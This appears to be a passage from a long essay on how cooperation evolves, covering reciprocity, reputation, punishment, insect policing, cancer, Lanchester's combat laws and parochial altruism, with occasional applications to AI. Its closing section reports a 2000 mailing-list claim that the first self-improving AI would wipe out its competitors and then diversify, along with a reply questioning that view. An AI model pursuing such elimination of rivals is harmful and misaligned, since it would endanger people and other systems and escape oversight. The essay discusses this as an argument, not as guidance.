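Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tit-for-tat easily resists constant defection once it is common, but a single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to every partner. If a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat and partners meet at random, tit-for-tat players average 20*x* − (1 − *x*) and defectors average 3*x*. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads only if *x* is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. AIs whose inspections catch 90% of defectors face the same threshold, because in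 both cases a defector gets help about one time in ten.

| Chance of another round, δ | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat spreads if its share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 1.5 or fewer | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

A little assortment can get the first few tit-for-tat players past the threshold. If they meet each other with probability *r* while they are rare, each has an expected payoff of 20*r* − (1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above 1/21. Without repetition, *r* would have to exceed 1/3.

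Repetition sustains cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know it is the tenth, both defect then, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore earns nothing in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Short games are a problem even when the end is uncertain. In the simulations of *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, cooperation was unlikely to evolve if players met for fewer than about ten rounds. The condition δ > *c*/*b* is much easier to meet, but it covers only an established population of tit-for-tat players facing one rival.

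Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that Hall cited as evidence for his moral ladder. Axelrod asked game theorists to submit programs and had each pair play 200 rounds, and tit-for-tat won. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that it cannot beat any single opponent, because it never defects more often than the other player. It won on total score by cooperating with the many entrants willing to cooperate, and another kind of tournament would have had a different winner.

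### Why tit-for-tat does not last

Hall's conclusion that cooperators can eventually become evolutionarily stable is too strong for the repeated game. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy that chooses its moves without randomness is evolutionarily stable. Tit-for-tat, for example, isn't stable against players who always cooperate. In a population of these two types, everyone cooperates in every round and gets 20, so selection doesn't keep unconditional cooperators rare.

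The share of unconditional cooperators can therefore rise by chance. A defector gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player but 30 from an unconditional cooperator, who helps in all ten rounds. If a share *y* of the population cooperates unconditionally, a rare defector can expect 3 + 27*y*, which is more than 20 once *y* exceeds 63%, so defectors spread. If enough tit-for-tat players are left once defectors have replaced the unconditional cooperators, the tit-for-tat players recover; otherwise, defectors take over.

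Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations cycle repeatedly from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back. Yet in some conditions the population spends almost all its time at tit-for-tat, so a strategy need not be evolutionarily stable to be the most common. García and Traulsen warn that including only these three strategies biases the results towards cooperation, because two of the three are cooperative. When they included every strategy that depends on the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but at a somewhat lower level.

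García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call the defectors' route an indirect invasion, in which a harmless mutant makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. When players can use any strategy, every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly, including constant defection. In a population of defectors, players who defect first and then copy their partner do as well as the rest, and once they are common, tit-for-tat can spread among them. The result does not depend on how sophisticated the strategies are. García and van Veelen conclude that the way new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the players' cognitive abilities do. This is evidence against Waser's view that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation, at least if the cooperation is supposed to come from reciprocity.

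Tit-for-tat cannot correct mistakes, which Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) list as one of its two weaknesses in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another accident changes the pattern. In a very long game, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare the accidents are.

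A more generous player sometimes forgives a defection. It can't do so too often, because a defector gets *b* each time the player forgives it. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a player in a very long game can forgive up to two thirds of defections before defectors do as well as cooperators.

Another strategy, called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because it keeps defecting against them after one accidental defection, so they cannot spread by random drift. But it cooperates with a constant defector every other round, and it resists defectors only if *b* is more than twice *c* and the game is long enough.

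Mistakes can restore evolutionary stability. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a strategy without randomness can be stable if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence occur sooner or later, so two strategies that would react differently no longer earn exactly the same. Tit-for-tat fails the best-reply condition because, when δ is 0.9, a player who retaliates after a partner's accidental defection can expect about 11 from the rest of the game, while one who forgives can expect 20. Constant defection meets the condition, so mistakes can also make a population of defectors stable.

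### Reputation

Partners who will never meet again can still reward cooperation if they know how the other has treated third parties. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Suppose that players meet at random, that each knows a partner's record with probability *q*, and that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator gets *b* − *c* per encounter and a defector gets *b*(1 − *q*), since it receives help only from those who do not know its record. Cooperators do better if

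*q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, players must know more than one record in three to keep defectors out. As with inspection and repetition, this does not let cooperators spread when they are rare. If players know nine records in ten, cooperators must again exceed 5.6% of the population before they can spread.

False reports raise the requirement. Suppose that a fraction ε of reports is false, so that some defectors appear good and some cooperators bad. In a population of cooperators, each receives and gives help except when a false report prevents it, and earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − *q*ε). A rare defector gets help unless its partner has a true report, and earns *b*[1 − *q*(1 − ε)]. Cooperators do better if

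*q*[*b*(1 − 2ε) + *c*ε] > *c*.

| False reports | Share of records that players must know (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% or more | not even 100% is enough |

This calculation assumes that players keep their good reputation when a false report leads them to refuse someone help. That depends on how others judge the refusal. If every refusal harms a player's reputation, cooperators damage their own by refusing to help defectors. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection in their model led to a rule that avoids this. Under this rule, individuals gain a good reputation by helping good individuals or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes a group of such rules, the "leading eight", under which nearly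 everyone cooperates once the whole population has adopted one of them.

Stern judging works best when everyone shares the same information, because a single false report can damage several reputations. If Ann hears a false report about Carl and refuses to help him, Ben, who knows that Carl is reliable, concludes that Ann is bad and refuses to help her. Anyone who still thinks well of Ann then concludes that Ben is bad.

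Most models also assume that everyone judges by the same rule. García and Traulsen describe simulations in which the rules could evolve, and cooperation collapsed when players could combine any of four ways of acting on reputations with any of 16 ways of assigning them. When all players help each other, they earn the same whichever rule they judge by, so rules that fail to identify defectors can become common by chance, much as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players.

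Reciprocity also requires lasting identities. A program that can open a new account after each defection avoids both retaliation from former partners and a bad reputation. When copies of a program share one account, one defecting copy can ruin the reputation of all the others.

### Large groups

In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that reciprocity becomes harder to establish as groups grow. Extending the two-player game to a group of *n* shows why. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 to produce a benefit of 3, which the other members share equally. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue only as long as every other member has cooperated. If all members are reciprocators, each gains a net 2 per round, the same as in a pair.

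A group with even one defector stops cooperating after the first round, so each reciprocator in it gives up 1 in that round and gets nothing back in later ones. When groups form at random, the chance that all *n* − 1 partners are reciprocators is *x*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With δ = 0.9, a group of reciprocators gains 18 per member in later rounds, so reciprocators spread only if 18*x*<sup>*n*−1</sup> is more than 1.

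| Group size | Reciprocators spread if their share is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |

A more tolerant rule would let cooperation survive in groups with some defectors, but those defectors would get the benefit in every round. Tolerance does make cooperation easier to start. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) concludes that strategies that need only a small fraction of the group to cooperate can invade when relatedness is modest, whereas those that need almost everyone to cooperate can invade only when it is high.

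Mistakes also do more damage in large groups. If each of 20 members defects by accident in 1% of rounds, about one round in five or six contains an accident, and under the strict rule the first accident ends cooperation for good. Part of the problem is that a member who stops contributing harms the whole group, not just the defector.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Contributors can aim punishment at the defector. In the five-member public goods game, a member gains 0.4 by not contributing. Suppose each contributor now gives up 0.1 to take 0.3 from every defector. If four members contribute and punish, the fifth gets 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 for defecting, compared with 2 for contributing. Two punishers are enough to make defection unprofitable, because together they take 0.6.

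The four punishers end up with 1.3 each. A member who contributed but left the punishing to the others would benefit from their work and end up with 1.4. Economists call this second-order free riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers provide a public good, which other cooperators can exploit. The group could also punish those who fail to punish, but that would burden whoever did it, so the same problem would arise at every further level.

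The second-order problem is smaller than the original one in that contributing lowers fitness in every round, while punishing lowers it only when someone defects. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), punishers do only slightly worse than other contributors when defectors are rare, so fairly weak selection between groups can preserve punishment. Without that selection, contributors who don't punish slowly replace those who do, until defectors can spread again.

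Punishment is also hard to start. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing and another 0.4 by punishing, while each defector still gets 0.3. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often punish free riders together, and only when doing so is worthwhile. A punisher that first checks whether enough others will join in avoids most of the losses of acting alone.

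Millidge explained anger as a means of punishing cheats. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, not just cooperation, if the group also punishes those who fail to punish. Suppose custom requires each member to destroy 1 unit of their own wealth every year, and anyone who refuses loses 1.2 units to punishers. Each member does better by obeying, although all would be richer without the custom. A few dissenters cannot change it, because they lose more than the conformists do.

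Punishers have less power over members who can leave. Someone who could live as well alone would not stay in a group that required its members to destroy wealth. A harmful custom therefore survives most easily where members cannot leave or where leaving would make them much worse off.

### Punishment in sixteen cities

Experiments show that many people will pay to punish others. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game for real money. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member.

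In one version, the round ended after the students saw what the others had contributed. In the other, they could then punish each other anonymously, spending one token to take three from another member. The table gives the average contributions in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
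| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city, whereas with it they held steady or rose, though at very different levels from city to city. Allowing punishment raised average contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some the increase was only just significant. It made no significant difference in the other five.

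The cities differed much less in how students treated free riders than in how they treated cooperators. In some cities, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

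Revenge is a likely motive. Students who had lost tokens to punishers in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess it was cooperators, who were the most likely to punish free riders. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The comparisons cover only 16 cities, all represented by students, so they can't establish cause and effect. But they do show that the same power to punish can nearly double cooperation in one population and fail to raise it in another.

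The results of selection models depend just as much on who can punish whom. García and Traulsen examined a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, in which players could also stay out and receive a fixed payoff of 1. If only cooperators can punish, and only defectors can be punished, punishers become the most common type in the long run. The option to stay out helps them because it yields a higher payoff than universal defection, which gives the population a way to escape it. If everyone can punish everyone, including those who stay out, cooperation collapses. It survives if players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, even when defectors can punish cooperators.

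### Policing in insect colonies

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that modern states reserve punishment for themselves partly because revenge does damage. Some insect colonies also suppress defectors, but without a central authority. Biologists call it policing when group members act to remove the gain from defecting.

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a son of the queen, so she would gain by laying eggs instead of working. The other workers would lose, because a queen mates with many males, which makes most workers half-sisters. If she mates with ten males who father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15. Each worker therefore does best if she is the only worker laying eggs, and workers eat the eggs that other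 workers lay.

Worker policing largely solves the problem of who will do the punishing. Eating an egg takes a worker very little effort, and she gains because the colony raises one of the queen's sons, to whom she is more closely related than to another worker's son. Policing also reduces the incentive to lay. If the police eat 98 of every 100 worker-laid eggs, a worker who gives up useful work to lay eggs will rarely produce a son.

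Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks tested this explanation in 2006 by comparing nine species of wasp and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies destroyed a larger share of the workers' eggs. Workers also showed more restraint in species where they were less closely related, the opposite of what one would expect from kinship alone. Less closely related workers gain more from policing each other, and the policing then makes egg-laying pointless. Kinship still matters, because a worker would gain nothing by raising unrelated young, however strictly others policed her.

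Police can be deceived. Workers from a parasitic line of the Cape honey bee, for example, invade the nests of other honeybees and lay eggs that the hosts' police fail to remove. They benefit from the hosts' labour while escaping the policing that restrains the hosts' own workers.

### Cancer

The cells of an animal's body cooperate even more closely than bees. According to *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, this cooperation probably never depended on reciprocity. Because the cells are clones, they don't need to reward each other for helping. But a body contains trillions of cells that divide over many years, so mutant defectors have many chances to arise. A tumour is a population of such defectors, which take food and oxygen from the blood and no longer do their share of the work.

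Bodies police their cells in several ways. Many damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, and the gene *TP53* helps trigger both responses. Immune cells kill some of the damaged cells that do neither. More than half of human cancers have mutations in *TP53*. Elephants, which have far more cells than humans and live for decades, have about twenty times as many copies of the gene as humans do.

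Selection between bodies favours this policing, because an animal that dies of cancer while young leaves fewer offspring. This selection weakens with age, because a tumour that appears after an animal has finished reproducing has little or no effect on how many descendants it leaves. Inside the body, however, selection favours tumour cells that the immune system fails to recognise. A drug that kills most of a tumour can likewise leave the resistant cells to multiply.

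Most tumours die with the body they exploit, but a few can spread to new bodies. Tasmanian devils, which are carnivorous marsupials, bite each other's faces when they fight, and in the 1990s a tumour began to spread between them through these bites. Its cells descend from a devil that died decades ago, and the tumour has since killed most of the devils in many parts of Tasmania.

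## When a cooperating group defeats individuals who fight alone

Millidge's argument starts with a cooperating group that defeats everyone who fights alone. This pressure comes from outside, whereas reciprocity, punishment and policing restrain defectors from inside a group. A simple formula from military theory gives how large the group's advantage can be.

### Lanchester's square law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses of two armies in 1916. In them, as *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains, losses depend on the size of each force and on its fighting value. Suppose that *A* fighters face *B* fighters, that everyone can strike at once, and that each fighter puts enemies out of action at the same constant rate *a*. Then

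d*A*/d*t* = −*aB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Multiplying the first equation by *A* and the second by *B* gives −*aAB* in both cases. *A*² and *B*² therefore fall at the same rate, and *A*² − *B*² stays constant throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's square law.

When a group of ten meets a single opponent, *B*² falls from 1 to 0, so *A*² falls from 100 to 99. If the group meets ten such opponents one at a time, *A*² falls to 90. The group then has √90, or about 9.5, fighters left, so it has lost about half a fighter in destroying a force as large as itself.

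| How the ten opponents fight | Fighters the group has left |
|---|---|
| One at a time | √90 = 9.5 |
| In five pairs, one pair at a time | √80 = 8.9 |
| In two groups of five, one group at a time | √50 = 7.1 |
| All at once | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the opponents staying apart. Ten loners who all attacked the group at the same moment would be evenly matched with it, even if they had never agreed to help each other. Loners who see the group coming therefore have a strong reason to join forces, and if they do, the contest becomes one between groups.

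The equations also leave out chance and assume that a loner weakens gradually as it takes damage. If each loner instead fights at full strength until it dies, and who dies next is random, the group loses about one member on average rather than half a member, and has a 39% chance of losing nobody.

### When numbers count for less

Members of the larger side can't always strike together. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* contrasts battles in which several animals gang up on an isolated opponent with battles fought as separate duels, where the rest of the larger group waits for an opponent to become free. In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, the larger side's advantage grows only in proportion to its numbers if it holds its extra fighters in reserve.

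Lanchester's linear law describes this second case. *A* − *B* now stays constant, so the group loses one member on average for each loner it defeats, and ten against ten is an even match whether or not one side is united. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5, between those of the two laws, which would leave the group with 7.8 fighters.

A strong enough individual can beat a group. Under the square law, a loner matches ten ordinary fighters if it has 100 times the fighting value of one of them, for example by striking ten times as fast and being ten times as hard to put out of action. Under the linear law, ten times the fighting value is enough. People almost never differ this much, but Hall's warning about AIs far more capable than others concerns this case.

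Large groups may also be harder to coordinate. Suppose members get in each other's way, so that each additional member reduces everyone's strike rate by 5% of a lone fighter's rate. A group of 14 is then the strongest, and a group of 20 is only as strong as a group of five.

Larger groups tend to win contests between animal groups. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviewed 33 studies, and in 25 of them larger groups won more often than expected by chance. Seven found no effect of size, and one, on vervet monkeys, found that smaller groups won more often. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males strongly influenced which group won, but so did the age of the oldest male, perhaps because he had the most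 fighting experience.

These studies compare groups with other groups, so they don't directly test the claim that a group beats individuals. But they suggest that the first claim in the hopeful argument is often true, at least among fighters of similar strength.

### Who does the fighting

A group of ten can beat ten loners even if some of its members don't fight. The table applies the square law to smaller numbers of fighters, with the loners still arriving one at a time.

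| Members who fight | Fighters lost | Risk to each fighter | Risk to each member who stays back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 5% | – |
| 9 | 0.57 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.55 | 39% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | The group is defeated |

If all ten fight, each has a 5% risk of being lost. A member who stays back avoids this risk and raises the risk to each of the other nine by only about one percentage point. The group still wins, and the member who stayed back shares in the victory, so victory is a public good and staying back is defection. The same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn.

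The temptation to withdraw disappears when only four are left to fight, because the group loses if any of them withdraws. A fighter may then do better to accept a 39% risk than to face certain defeat. This resembles the snowdrift game, in which some players do the work and others let them. The four who fight still leave fewer offspring on average than the six who stay back.

### A contest inside a contest

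Competition between groups might still make members struggle less with each other. The biologists H. Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler modelled this in 2007 as a tug-of-war within groups, nested inside a tug-of-war between groups. According to ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'*, they concluded that competition between groups ultimately gives rise to a superorganism, here an insect colony whose members act almost like parts of one body.

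In a simplified model, *m* groups of *n* unrelated members compete for a fixed amount of food. Each member divides its effort between winning food for the group and competing with groupmates for a share of it. A group's share of the food equals its share of the total effort that all groups put into winning food. A member's share of its group's food equals its share of the total effort that the group's members put into competing with each other.

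Let *s* be the fraction of its effort that each member spends on the internal struggle. Spending slightly more gives a member a larger slice of the group's food but makes the whole portion smaller. The two effects balance when

(1 − 1/*n*)/*s* = (1 − 1/*m*)/[*n*(1 − *s*)],

which gives *s* = *m*(*n* − 1)/(*mn* − 1). If members are related, each also counts the food that its group-mates get, weighted by *r*, as in Hamilton's rule. The table gives *s* for groups of five.

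| Competing groups | *s* when members are unrelated | *s* when *r* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 57% |
| 10 | 82% | 43% |
| Very many | 80% | 40% |

Competition between groups reduces conflict within each group, but the effect is small when members are unrelated. Even with very many rival groups, unrelated members spend four fifths of their effort competing with each other. Among siblings, the same competition reduces this to two fifths, so rivalry between groups works best when members already have another reason to cooperate.

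In the first row, the group has eliminated every rival, so it gets all the food however little effort its members direct outwards, and they put all their effort into competing with each other. A complete victory therefore removes the pressure that made them cooperate.

### Students in competing groups

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, tested the effect of competition between groups on 192 Finnish students. The students played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four for real money. Each student received 20 units per round and decided how many to contribute. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so a student got back only half of each unit they contributed.

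The students also played ten rounds of a second version, half of them before the first version and half after it. After each round, the researchers paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. Each extra unit contributed raised a group's earnings by 1 and its result in the competition by 2, which gave each member another half unit. The contributor got the whole unit back, so contributing no longer changed their own earnings.

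On average, students earned 251 units over the ten rounds without competition and 333 with it. They would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed and 400 if everyone had contributed everything, so average contributions were about 5 units per round without competition and 13 with it. Contributions fell from round to round in the ordinary game but stayed nearly constant in the competitive one. In the competitive game, students also reported more anger at members who contributed less than they did, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt when they earned more than the others, even though the other members were anonymous strangers they met for a single round.

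The experiment shows that rivalry can change how people treat their own group even when they can't build a reputation or punish anyone. But the experiment removed the cost of contributing, so it does not show that students would make sacrifices for their group. A contributor still ended each round one unit behind a group-mate who had kept that unit, so selection within groups would favour defectors. Puurtinen and Mappes add that in their game one group always won what the other lost, whereas a real war can leave both sides worse off.

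### Altruism and hostility together

Puurtinen and Mappes made the groups compete. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how conflict between groups could itself evolve. They simulated a population in which individuals inherit two traits. Altruists contribute to a public good in their group, while nonaltruists don't. Parochial individuals are hostile to other groups, while tolerant individuals benefit from peaceful exchange with them.

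| Type | Contributes to its group | Can gain from peace with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No |

Inside a group, selection favours tolerant nonaltruists. A contributor gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that all 26 members of the group share, for a net loss of more than 0.009. A peaceful encounter with another group gives a tolerant individual up to 0.026 and a parochial one nothing.

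The population consists of 20 groups, each of which meets another group once per generation. A meeting is more likely to become hostile the more parochial members either group has. A hostile meeting leads to war more often when one group has a much larger share of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are parochial altruists, a hostile meeting between them has a 30% chance of ending in war. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides, and if the stronger group wins, 75% of the losing group's survivors also die. The winners' offspring replace the dead.

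The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most individuals were tolerant nonaltruists, only 4% were parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of individuals were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Changes between the states were rare but quick, and could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

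Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread alone. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and their contributions don't help their group expand because group size is fixed in peacetime. Parochial individuals who aren't altruists miss the benefits of peace and gain nothing in return. Together, the two traits lead groups to start wars and win them. Each parochial altruist would still leave more offspring as another type, so selection within groups worked against them throughout.

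Parochial altruists can spread because, when their group wins a war, the group-mates they help are mostly parochial altruists too, and the losers they fight mostly are not. The wars themselves create this assortment, without kinship or anyone choosing similar partners. It weakens when groups are larger or more people move between them. In the standard simulations, a quarter of the population moved to another group each generation.

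This assortment arises partly from the assumption that evenly matched groups avoid war, which may not hold for all species. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* found that, in 633 contests over 21 years, groups with many males tended to escalate however strong their rivals were. Mongooses are poor evidence about humans, but they show that groups don't always compare themselves with their opponents before escalating.

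Part of the model's conclusion also follows from its assumption that tolerant altruists never fight, even to defend themselves. A type that traded peacefully with outsiders and fought only when attacked might do better than any of the four types in the model. Choi and Bowles showed that genes for the two traits could have spread together, but they found no evidence that such genes exist. They also note that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism.

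### Was ancestral warfare deadly enough?

In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the simulated population per generation, less than a third of the share that Choi and Bowles considered likely for early humans. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) collected estimates from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources and found that war caused about 14% of deaths on average. The estimates range from 0% at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia.

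He then calculated the largest cost, *c*\*, that altruists could bear and still become more common. Suppose that the loser of a conflict dies out, while the winner doubles in size and splits in two. Let *d* be the share of deaths due to war. Half the groups in conflicts lose, so a group has a chance of 2*d* of being in a conflict in each generation. The Price equation then gives

*c*\* = 4*dw*[*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*].

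Here *F* is the share of genetic variance that lies between groups, *n* is the group size, and *w* measures how strongly a group's share of altruists affects its chance of winning. Bowles set *w* at 2, so a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time. The table gives his results for three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where *F* is about 0.04.

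| | Deaths due to war | *c*\* in groups of 26 | *c*\* in very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tiwi | 10% | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 | 0.015 |

These costs are substantial. Without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations. In groups of 26, nearly half of *c*\* comes from the term 1/*n*, the altruist's own share in the greater chance of victory. The rest comes from differences between groups.

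The data are biased in both directions. Archaeologists may be more likely to study and publish skeletons with signs of violence, and they can't always tell whether a victim died in a war or in a quarrel within the group. But many violent deaths leave no trace on bones. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Some of the peoples in the ethnographic sources had also been affected by farmers or states. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki counts the role of warfare in human evolution among the most contentious topics in the field, with one side arguing that war is ancient and the other that it is recent.

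Better data on deaths might not settle the matter. Bowles gives the example of an altruist who fights and has a 20% risk of dying in a war that the group wins, while in a lost war everyone dies. The cost of fighting is then 0.2*d*, and *d* cancels out because *c*\* also contains it. Fighters increase if *w*[*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*] is above 0.05, however common war is. In Arnhem Land, *w* would have to be above about 0.6 in groups of 26 and above 1.2 in very large ones. The frequency of war matters for altruism that also has costs in peacetime, but whether fighting itself spreads depends largely on *w*, which Bowles acknowledges nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. If Lanchester's equations applied exactly, the side with more fighters would always win, and war would have a much stronger effect than he estimated.

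### Repeated play combined with group competition

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues argue in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) that we can't tell whether war favoured cooperation without also knowing which groups fought each other and who died. For example, cooperation gives a group no advantage in a fight against an equally cooperative group descended from it.

A simulation of 40 groups of 24 individuals compared competition between groups with repeated interactions inside them. In each interaction, two players start with one unit each. The first gives any part of their unit to the second, who then gives any part of their own to the first, and every gift doubles in value. If both give everything, they end with 2 units each, and if both give nothing, they keep 1 each. In repeated games, each player responds to the other's last gift.

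Repetition alone failed because players could give any amount, not just all or nothing. At first, selection favoured escalators, who respond to a gift with a larger one until both players give everything. Escalators can be strict or lenient, but both kinds earn 2 when they play other escalators. Selection therefore does little to keep them strict, just as it doesn't keep unconditional cooperators rare among tit-for-tat players.

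Lenient escalators are vulnerable to players who answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, a strategy Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. One such player gives 0.3 plus 40% of the last gift received. With a strict escalator, who gives 0.2 plus 80% of the last gift, this player earns about 1.74 per game in the long run, less than the 2 that escalators earn together. With a lenient escalator, who gives 0.9 plus 10%, the same player earns 2.25. Ambiguous players then spread, but they earn only 1.5 with each other, and a player who never gives earns 1.6 from them. In the simulations, players who always gave less than they received eventually took over.

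When each pair of players met only once, competition between groups also failed to produce cooperation within groups in most conditions. It succeeded only if no more than 8 of the 24 members could migrate per generation, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration came before the game, so that members did not carry their gains to another group before the groups competed.

When repeated play and competition between groups were combined, cooperation within groups often evolved in conditions where neither mechanism could sustain it alone, and it rose far above the sum of what each produced separately. Repeated play made full cooperation possible but fragile, and competition between groups favoured those that had not yet lost it. Only 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, so large differences between them were not necessary. The result also held when players made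 mistakes.

Individuals in the combined model could also cooperate with members of other groups, and they evolved separate strategies for doing so. They began generously with their own group and then increased what they gave, but they began with small gifts to outsiders and then gave less than they received.

Members of two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, had played the same game. Each player had five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and knew only which group the partner belonged to. First movers gave much more to partners from their own group. Second movers escalated with partners from their own group and returned less than they had received to partners from the other group. The combined model predicts these responses, but neither mechanism does on its own.

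The behaviour matches the model strikingly well, but the evidence comes from two communities and can't show how the behaviour arose. People could have learned to treat insiders and outsiders differently without inheriting a tendency to do so. Each pair played only once, so the game doesn't show whether players would escalate over many rounds.

### Cooperation that stops at the edge of the group

Cooperation that spreads because it helps groups defeat other groups tends to be parochial. Helping an outsider doesn't help one's own group win and may strengthen the rival. In the students' game, the extra value of a contribution came from the other group's loss.

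Parochial cooperators can be hostile to outsiders or merely indifferent to them. Choi and Bowles found hostility, but they had assumed that only parochial altruists fight. Efferson and colleagues did not assume this, and their simulated individuals became stingy with outsiders rather than aggressive. One reason is that dealings with outsiders had little effect on fitness, so selection on behaviour towards them was weak. People can evidently favour insiders without a present enemy. The Ngenika and Perepka, who live about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no hostilities between them, also gave less to each other than to their own people.

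The third claim in the hopeful argument depends on agents that are generous both within and beyond their own group. In Choi and Bowles's model, these are the tolerant altruists, and they are rare in both of the states where the population spends most of its time. In the peaceful state, groups get on well but few members make sacrifices for anyone. In the warlike state, most members make sacrifices for their own group and use the resulting strength against other groups.

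## Whether selection favours agents that value cooperation or agents that calculate it

The parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation fight for their group because the model defines them that way. The simulation would run the same whether they love their group or have calculated that victory is worth the risk. The motive matters once circumstances change, because an agent whose cooperation is instrumental, meaning that it cooperates only to serve another goal, stops when cooperating no longer serves that goal.

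### Whose subgoal it is

In September 2000, Leitl told the Extropians that the first AI able to improve itself would wipe out its competitors and then "radiate", or branch into many different kinds, as animals have done. Yudkowsky asked what supergoal would make branching a good subgoal. He thought it would not help an AI that wanted to be friendly, survive, be happy or bring about some state of the world, and that an AI would branch only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

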